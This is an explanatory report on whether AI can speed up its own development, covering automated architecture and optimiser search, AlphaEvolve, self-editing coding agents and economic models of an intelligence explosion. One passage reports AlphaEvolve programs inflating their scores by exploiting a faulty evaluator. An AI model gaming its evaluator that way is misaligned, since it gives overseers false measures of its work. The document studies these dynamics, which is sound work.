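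Google researchers also tried to improve the Transformer itself. *Neural Architecture Search on Efficient Transformers and Beyond* (2022) describes the Evolved Transformer of 2019 as the pioneering attempt. Its search started with the ordinary Transformer and produced a version that did better on four translation benchmarks, according to *AutoTrans* (2020). But here too, random search was competitive. *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020) reported beating the Evolved Transformer with a simple random search in a smaller, carefully designed space.

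So, Mańke and colleagues (2021), in *Primer*, looked for improvements to the Transformer by varying the basic operations in its code. They found random programs useless as starting points, since 78% of those as long as a Transformer broke down within five minutes of training. They therefore started with copies of the human-designed Transformer and tried about 25,000 variants, spending an average of 1.1 hours on each. Most of the gain came from two small changes. One squared the output of a simple function inside each layer, and the other added a small filter to attention, the part of a Transformer that relates words to one another.

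Primer's gains held up fairly well at larger scale. With 500 million adjustable numbers, it matched a Transformer of the same size using less than a quarter of the training computation. With 1.9 billion, it needed a third of the computation. So and colleagues left out another of the evolved changes, a reshaping of the layers, because it helped dramatically at 35 million adjustable numbers but much less in larger models. Primer did not replace the Transformer, but its squared function is still used. It is one of four such functions that the random searches in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) could choose from.

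Programs have also searched for better optimisers, the rules that turn a network's errors into changes to its numbers. The usual choice is Adam, a hand-designed rule, or a close relative. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this job instead. Training it took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU-month is one of Google's AI chips running for a month). They reported that VeLO was over 16 times faster than a tuned version of Adam on more than 14% of their test tasks. An independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found VeLO no faster than its competitors at reducing training error on an outside benchmark, and noted that users must specify the length of the training run in advance.

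A search over short programs did better, producing Lion, which *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced. Lion uses only the direction in which each number should move, and moves every number by the same amount. It cut the training computation of some image generators by a factor of up to 2.3, but on language models it was only similar to Adam or somewhat better. Google has used it to train models that predict clicks on search advertisements. The survey *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that Lion's equal-sized steps can keep some models from settling on a solution. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that independently arrived at a similar rule. This is some evidence that the idea is sound, but that search tested each candidate for only 500 training steps.

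### Why no runaway loop followed

People set the limits of each of these searches. A program could find the best combination of the components in its search space, but it couldn't add a new kind of component or switch to a more important problem. When a space had no improvements left, someone had to define a new one. Widening the space gave limited help because most random changes then produced programs that didn't work.

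The networks that the searches found also weren't better at searching. Zoph and Le's controller improved as it searched, but the image classifiers it designed couldn't do the controller's job. Zoph and Le also searched for a recurrent cell, a component of networks that process sequences. Their controller was a recurrent network, so they could in principle have rebuilt it with the new cell. But the controller was tiny, and almost all the computation went into training the candidates, so a better controller would have saved time only by reducing the number of candidates needed. Where random search does nearly as well, a better controller can't reduce that number by much.

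A faster optimiser would come closer to creating a self-reinforcing loop, since it speeds up the training of every candidate, including later optimisers. VeLO might have worked this way if it had been consistently faster, but even then it could only have improved one part of machine learning. Decades before *AutoML-Zero*, some researchers looked for programs that improve themselves. Real and colleagues mention in the paper that they deliberately dropped self-improvement as a requirement.

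### Searches guided by language models

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that keeps the evolutionary search but uses language models to make the changes. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) sets out the steps. A programmer supplies working code, instructions, and an evaluator, a program that scores each new version. AlphaEvolve picks earlier versions from its database and puts them in a prompt, and the language models propose changes. The evaluator runs and scores the results, and AlphaEvolve adds the best correct programs to the database.

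Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Training consists largely of multiplying large grids of numbers, which a chip must first divide into smaller pieces. The best way to divide them depends on the chip. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve received only measured running times and no details of the hardware. It found better divisions than experts had, which made one important multiplication routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

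Doing the same work 23% faster takes about 19% less time. Since total training time fell by only 1%, the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of it. The other gains that Google DeepMind reported were also larger for the part improved than for the whole system. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and AlphaEvolve made one attention routine up to 32.5% faster. Optimising a routine also took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work, which saved the engineers time.

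By the next year, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its chips. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to improve the rules for managing fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used the system to double the training speed of one of its largest models. It is hard to compare this with the 1% gain at Google, where experts had spent years on the code, without knowing how carefully Klarna's engineers had already tuned their model.

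*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) applies the same sort of search to the searching system's own code. The system's name comes partly from computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 idea of a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite would help. Such proofs are almost never practical, so the 2025 system tests its changes instead. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus the code that provides its tools and controls how it works. The agent edits that code, and the edited versions that can still program go into an archive from which later versions are made. Its score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. It also did better than a version in which the agent making the edits never changed, which is direct evidence that improving the editor helped.

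However, the system's underlying language model did not change, so the gains came from making better use of it. The agent also could not edit the procedure that chose which ancestors to build on. Later work has relaxed this second limit. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the Hyperagents system lets the agent edit the improvement procedure as well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), estimates how promising an agent is from all the agents descended from it, which natural selection cannot do.

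### Agents that run training experiments

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. According to Garry's List, a person writes a page of instructions, and a coding agent edits a single file of about 630 lines that contains a small language model and its training code. The agent makes a change, trains the model briefly, and keeps the change only if the model predicts text better.

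Karpathy left the agent running for two days on nanochat, a small model he had already tuned. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The same changes worked on a model twice as deep, where gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. That is a good result for two days without supervision, and it is more convincing because the changes transferred to a larger model, though that model was still tiny by current standards. Many of the changes listed from another of Karpathy's runs adjusted settings, such as how fast the model learns or how many examples it sees at once.

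People had already achieved far more on the same problem. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that OpenAI took 168 hours and spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Karpathy's code had cut this to about two hours and $48 before the agent started. That drop took seven years, and some of it came from better chips.

Some experiments from 2026 help show whether such agents do more than adjust settings. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both the architecture and the training recipe. The researchers held its first architecture fixed and let it adjust only the recipe for 160 trials. This helped on all six tasks, but searching for a new architecture helped far more on five of them. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), agents ran 10,469 experiments in 27 days to build a system that detects collisions in dashcam video. After 50 trials,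 guided search had reached a score of 0.985 out of 1, against 0.965 for random search, so its shortfall from a perfect score was less than half as large.

These comparisons answer the objection Li and Talwalkar raised in 2019 better than the older methods could, though only on small problems. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) goes further by training the agent on the results of its own experiments, as Zoph and Le trained their controller. It reports that the agent beat human experts on nanochat with a single GPU. Practice makes the agent a better searcher, but the improved nanochat model is not used as the next searcher.

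### What a 1% gain is worth

Suppose a company's next training run would take 100 days, and an AI system finds a way to cut training time by 1%. The company gets the same model one day earlier. If it uses the same improvement in ten such runs, one after another, they take 990 days instead of 1,000. A one-off optimisation like this makes progress 1% faster, and the gain stays at 1% however many times the company uses it.

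The company could instead use all 100 days to train a slightly better model, with about 1% more effective compute. Effective compute has recently grown about elevenfold a year, so 1% more equals a day and a half of ordinary progress. That gain is unlikely to make the model noticeably better at research.

Suppose the system needs 50 days to find a 1% gain. If later models are no better at finding gains, ten gains take 500 days. If each new model finds the next gain in 10% less time than the one before, ten gains take about 326 days. Only the second case is a closed loop that speeds itself up. That case assumes that later gains are no harder to find than earlier ones, which is doubtful.

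Small gains can still matter if there are enough of them. It takes about 69 successive cuts of 1% to halve training time. To match the 2.5-fold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency since GPT-2, a company would need about 91 such cuts a year, or one every four days. If each gain were 11%, like Karpathy's, it would need eight a year, or about one every six weeks. An agent that could find gains that large and that often on the largest models, after people had already found the easy ones, would match the historical rate on its own. Nanochat is too small to show whether that is possible.

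### What language models change

A language model can edit any part of a program, so people no longer have to list every allowed component in advance. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, when the model runs out of its own proposals, it builds search spaces for an ordinary architecture search to explore. On one task, though, the spaces it built from one starting design repeatedly failed the researchers' checks.

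The proposed changes are also much better than random ones. A language model is trained on a large amount of code and many machine learning papers, so most of the code it writes will at least run. Random mutations can work too, but they need many tries. Primer's search went through about 25,000 variants, and AutoML-Zero tested thousands of programs a second on each processor core.

The largest change is that the system searching for improvements is now a product of machine learning, so the improvements it finds can go into its successor. The image classifiers of 2018 couldn't search for anything. Google DeepMind expects AlphaEvolve to improve as language models improve, and anyone running it can switch to the newest model as soon as it is available.

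People still have to specify what counts as an improvement, and an agent that optimises the wrong score for two days produces 700 useless experiments. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that someone must write an evaluator that the search can't exploit, and that advice in the prompt strongly affects the results. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months adjusting their goals for AlphaEvolve. Some of its programs had raised their scores by returning an unexpected kind of output that the evaluator scored incorrectly. A training run is easier to score than most research because speed and prediction error are simple to measure, while it is harder to judge whether a new idea is worth months of computing power.

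AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time makes it part of a feedback loop, since it helped train the models it runs on. But the saving alone doesn't show that those models found the next improvement any faster. To measure that, researchers could give an older and a newer model the same search problem, code and number of chips, and compare how quickly they find improvements. They would also need to work out how much of the newer model's advantage came from earlier AI-found improvements rather than from extra chips and human ideas.

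## When does the loop speed itself up, and when does it fade?

Progress accelerates by itself only if better AI adds to research faster than improvements get harder to find. Economists already had an equation for this, because they had tried to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and others have since applied it to single technologies. For AI software it is:

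growth rate of *A* = θ × *I*^λ ÷ *A*^β

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is research effort, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace. The symbol ^ means "to the power of".

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how the pace of progress changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually below 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many.

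The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve halves every time efficiency doubles. If β is 0.5, it falls by 29%.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain how to estimate it from past growth without knowing λ or β separately. Suppose research effort has grown by 10% a year and efficiency by 20% a year, both steadily. The extra effort speeds progress up by about λ × 10% a year, and the growing difficulty slows it down by about β × 20%. Since the pace is steady, these must cancel, so λ/β is 20/10, or 2. Under steady growth, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity in *The Dynamics of Intelligence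 Explosions*.)

### Replacing the researchers with software

In Jones's equation, companies hire the researchers, and better software doesn't produce more of them. With a fixed staff, ideas get harder to find as *A* rises, so growth slows.

Now suppose AI does all of the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort *I* is then proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes:

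growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress speeds itself up. If λ is smaller, progress slows with each improvement. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. This version leaves out the need for chips to test ideas, which may hold the loop back even when r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a simpler picture. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. If it takes 2 papers to double efficiency, the same chips can run two researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes 6 papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is fading. But if the second doubling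 takes only 3 papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress fades only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last.

### Three values of r

The simplest case to calculate is λ = 1, with no duplication of effort. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take this long:

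| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Time to an eightfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | about 26 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 84 months |

With r = 2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 41 months. Efficiency would rise only eightfold in the first 26 months, with all the remaining growth in the last 15. Real software can't improve without limit, because r must fall as the software approaches the best that the chips allow.

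Duplication of effort makes the acceleration much gentler. If λ is 0.3 and r is still 2, the doublings take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months, and the series adds up to about ten years. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but λ strongly affects how sharply. Duplication also makes fading gentler. With r = 0.5 and λ = 0.3, the doublings take 12, 14.8 and 18.2 months.

### Estimates of r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues tracked Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, measuring how much less computation it needed to reach the same playing strength. Their central estimate of r is about 0.83, so Stockfish's progress would fade if it could do its developers' work.

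Forethought's paper lists Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software: 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for how little data reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming (a common kind of optimisation problem) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide efficiency gains of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and degrees to get 4, though they advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt". Their overall range is 1 to 4, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed number of chips, since past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year.

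The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), combines four measures of progress. It gives the most weight to the fall in computation needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science test. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year on this combined measure, while staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two logarithmic growth rates is 1.07. Tadepalli also tabulates the 2025 estimates of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

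| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields, adjusted for fixed chips | – | 0.5–2 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | Image recognition, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
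| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, so their estimate deserves more weight than the one for chess. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

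But these ranges understate the uncertainty, because it isn't clear what to count as research effort. For a chess program, it could mean the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on software that plays games. In a young field the narrower group usually grows faster, which gives a lower r. Ignoring growth in chips for experiments makes r too high, because progress that the chips made possible is attributed to researchers. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect, which is a problem for a method meant to measure that effect.

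How progress is measured matters just as much. Epoch found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every 9 months. OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Using OpenAI's figure instead of Epoch's would lower the estimate of r for image recognition from 1.4 to about 0.8, which would mean that the loop fades instead of accelerating.

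### How Forethought gets to 1.2

The 1.2 in the table comes from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. They start with the 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times.

They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which are worth more than extra copies of the old model. They raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better prompting. They lower it to 3 because the number of chips for experiments would stop growing. They then lower it to 1.7, using the ratio of 9 to 16 months, because researchers would lose the easy improvements that appear whenever computing scales up. Finally, they subtract 0.5 to get 1.2, because returns should shrink as software approaches its limits.

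The adjustments are reasonable, but the result depends heavily on their sizes. For example, the doubling for capability is a compromise between small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the right factor were 1.5, the same steps would end at about 0.9. To allow for such errors, Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which runs from a third of their estimate to three times it.

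They conclude that progress has about a 60% chance of speeding up after full automation, at least at first. This figure follows from their range of 0.4 to 3.6, because they give equal probability to equal percentage steps within it, and about 58% of those steps lie above 1. The figure is a fair summary of their uncertainty rather than a measured result.

### The jump at full automation

The value of r describes how the pace of progress changes once AI does all the research, but the pace may also jump when AI takes over the work. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Progress would speed up much less, because the AI systems would duplicate each other's work and share the same chips for experiments. In their simple economic model, the extra researchers multiply the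 pace by 2.8 and the faster thinking by 5.5, for a total of about 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave answers that implied a 10-fold speed-up in software progress when they estimated the total, and a 28-fold speed-up when they estimated each source of improvement separately.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. These figures are deliberately cautious, partly because weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements by then.

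At Davidson and Houlden's median values, the loop adds little further acceleration. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 once software has completed a sixth of the doublings possible before it reaches its limits. But a year at a steady eightfold pace would still deliver eight years of software progress. They count this as four years of overall AI progress because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to chips.

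This helps explain why they forecast a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. An eightfold jump would be enough for that even if r were exactly 1. They give only about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in one year, which would usually require r to stay above 1 for a long time.

How long it could stay there depends on how much more efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guess that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before reaching its limits. They assume that human learning is 100 to a million times as efficient as the training of the first AI that can do all AI research, and that training could eventually become 10,000 to ten billion times as efficient as human learning. They call this their most uncertain assumption. A wrong guess would affect how far the acceleration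 goes much more than when it starts.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research. In their analysis, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The three elasticities measure how much algorithmic efficiency responds to research effort (this is r), how much research effort responds to AI capability, and how much AI capability responds to algorithmic efficiency.

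Forethought's condition is a special case of this one. If AI does all the research and every 1% gain in efficiency supplies 1% more AI researchers, the last two elasticities multiply to 1, so the condition reduces to r > 1. When people do part of the work, the same gain in efficiency adds less to research effort, so r has to be higher.

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of capability, so acceleration requires a 4.5-point gain to roughly double research effort. That is about 15% more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to the newer model would have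 to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The measured gain is smaller. When Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the best Claude model of February 2025, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research productivity by about 48%, short of the 100% needed to keep the loop from fading. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56.

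Even 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures the uplift to labour, which is larger than the resulting speed-up in research overall.

But an average can hide a rising trend. If the first 10 of the 16 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last 6 raised that to 4 times, the early points would have added 4% each and the recent ones 18% each, which is above the threshold. Nobody has published the data to check this, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

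The threshold depends on r. If r is 1.9, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, each point needs to add only about 8%, and the measured 9% would already be enough. If r is 0.83, as in chess, each point needs to add nearly 19%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing faster than the calibration assumes, which would mean a lower r unless algorithmic efficiency has also been improving faster.

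In a note published by METR, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think the productivity gains are still below the threshold but likely approaching it. The loop probably wasn't sustaining itself in mid-2026, but the gap to the threshold is small compared with the errors in the data.

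### Why an acceleration might stop

A product that is above 1 today may not stay above 1. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect could end because most of the remaining cost of training comes from parts that AI can't improve, or because the parts it can improve have little room for improvement. If a routine already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

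Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the loop depends only on the skills that help AI research. AI systems could become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result quickly, without improving as much at messier work. In that case the loop would bring forward milestones in programming and mathematics more than milestones such as outperforming people at every job.

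### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Most estimates of r treat a smarter model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all).

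In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI work doesn't grow.

Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and each has to exceed 1 for the loop to speed itself up. The capability figure relies on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. Tadepalli estimates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. This assumes that a model that can complete long test tasks can also complete real research tasks of the same length, which is generous because real tasks often have no clear test of success.

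Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but Tadepalli points out that this isn't the probability of an acceleration, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more informative result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, which makes it the likelier obstacle. Progress accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, and in none of those in the slowest fifth. AI companies could therefore settle much of the disagreement by publishing how quickly the cost of running models of a fixed ability is falling.

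### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

We can't tell from rapid progress whether r is above 1. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of disease. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case, and shrinks if it causes fewer. Burtsev's number is the extra research productivity from an AI improvement divided by how much harder further improvements have become.

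Suppose an improvement could raise research productivity by 6%, but only half of that gain, 3%, survives testing and reaches the next model. If the next improvement is also 4% harder to find, the reproduction number is 3 divided by 4, or 0.75, so each gain leads to a smaller one and the effect dies out.

If the company then doubles its spending on research, improvements arrive faster, but each one still brings 3% and requires 4%, so the reproduction number stays at 0.75 however fast progress becomes. Conversely, a loop with a reproduction number just above 1 strengthens so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

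Burtsev also shows that companies can sustain the loop together even when none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from each other's, through published research or shared tools. Their combined number is 1.1. Most estimates of r for a whole field already include some of this exchange, so they may be too high for a single company that stops learning from its rivals.

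### How a fading loop can still save time

The loop can shorten a timeline even if r is 1 or less. Suppose efficiency doubles every 12 months, and then AI takes over all the research and makes it eight times as fast. The next doubling takes 1.5 months. If r is 0.5 and λ is 1, each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The table shows how long after the takeover a milestone would arrive.

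| Doublings needed | At the old pace | With a fading loop (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 36 months | 10.5 months |
| 5 | 60 months | 46.5 months |
| 6 | 72 months | 94.5 months |

In this example, a milestone three doublings away arrives more than two years early, even though the loop is fading. A milestone six doublings away arrives late, but only because the example holds chips fixed after the takeover, while the old pace depended on adding both chips and staff. A company that kept buying chips would get there sooner.

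With milder fading, the gains last longer. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software capability after full automation takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as capable in under a year, which they guess is similar to the current yearly improvement from software and chips combined.

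The loop can also save time before full automation. In Burtsev's scenario without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of work, arrives after 24 years and a much more capable superintelligence after 96. With a weak loop, whose reproduction number never rises above about 0.18, the times fall to about 21 and 74 years. With a loop strong enough to push that number just above 1 for a while, they fall to about 13 and 25 years.

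Burtsev set the 24 years to fit surveys of experts and chose the loop's strength to illustrate different cases, so these dates aren't forecasts. The later milestone gains more here, unlike in the table above, because Burtsev keeps human effort the same with and without the loop. AI help then only adds to what people would have done anyway, and the time it saves builds up over the whole path.

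## Would scarce computing power, data or human judgement hold the loop back?

In Jones's equation, as applied to AI, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. If the number of chips stays fixed, a thousand extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. Data could also run short, and so could human judgement about what to try next.

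### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five for writing code and five for running experiments. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half weeks. Even if AI makes the coding instantaneous, the project still takes five weeks, so speeding up the coding alone can at most double the pace.

Coding and experiments are complements in this project, because more of one is worth little without more of the other. They would be closer to substitutes if researchers could use the time saved on coding to plan better and get by with fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A σ of 0 means that two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of one input limits how much can be achieved by adding more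 of the other, but there is no such limit if σ is 1 or above.

The usual formula for research effort *F*, with labour *L*, experiment compute *K* and equal weight on each, is:

*F* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ = 0.5, this gives the same answers as the ten-week project. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when AI multiplies labour but the number of chips stays the same.

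| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Any amount | 1 | 2 | 16 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

A σ below 1 limits how much extra labour can speed up research, but the speed-up may still be large. At 0.8, the ceiling is 16 times the old pace. At 0.5, it is twice the old pace, which would still halve the remaining wait for a milestone.

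*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive software growth with a fixed supply of chips. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

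The middle case also requires a high r. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour then makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for the loop to speed itself up with a fixed supply of chips. Taken at face value, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models is just above that threshold, and the other recent estimates of about 1.1 to 1.3 are below it.

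### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and the amount of computation used in training, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing and staff are substitutes if companies use far more computing per employee when it gets cheaper relative to staff, and complements if they barely change the mix.

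The raw-compute model has two inputs, labour and research computing. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages, and computing per employee rose even faster than the price fell. The estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

Their frontier-experiments model assumes that larger models need larger experiments. It replaces research computing with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses for training. Chips got cheaper, but training runs grew so quickly that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as its price rises must find it hard to replace, so in this model labour and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable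 from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

So the two models disagree because the price of a chip-hour fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. The data can't settle which price matters. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed. It also puts training computing on both sides of their equation, and the frontier-experiments estimate then depends only on how headcounts moved with prices. The ratio itself is doubtful, since the estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development computing for experiments implies that experiments used far more computing than training. An error in the ratio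 would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The raw-compute estimate isn't solid either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated chip prices differently, it fell from above 1 to 0.89, though they describe the result as qualitatively similar. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which AI companies would give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

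### Getting more out of the same chips

People who expect a large effect from the loop reply that AI systems doing research would use chips differently from the way people do now. Forethought argues that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs and could keep doing so, which would let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, if an algorithm makes every training run three times as efficient, a test of last year's model needs a third as much compute. But the company also has a better frontier model to test, so the number of frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Forethought's argument therefore works best for questions that researchers can settle on models well behind the frontier.

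AI researchers could also choose experiments more carefully. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and 5 of them lead to an improvement. If better judgement raises that number to 20, progress is four times as fast with no new chips. The largest possible gain, if all 100 succeeded, would be an enormous twentyfold speed-up.

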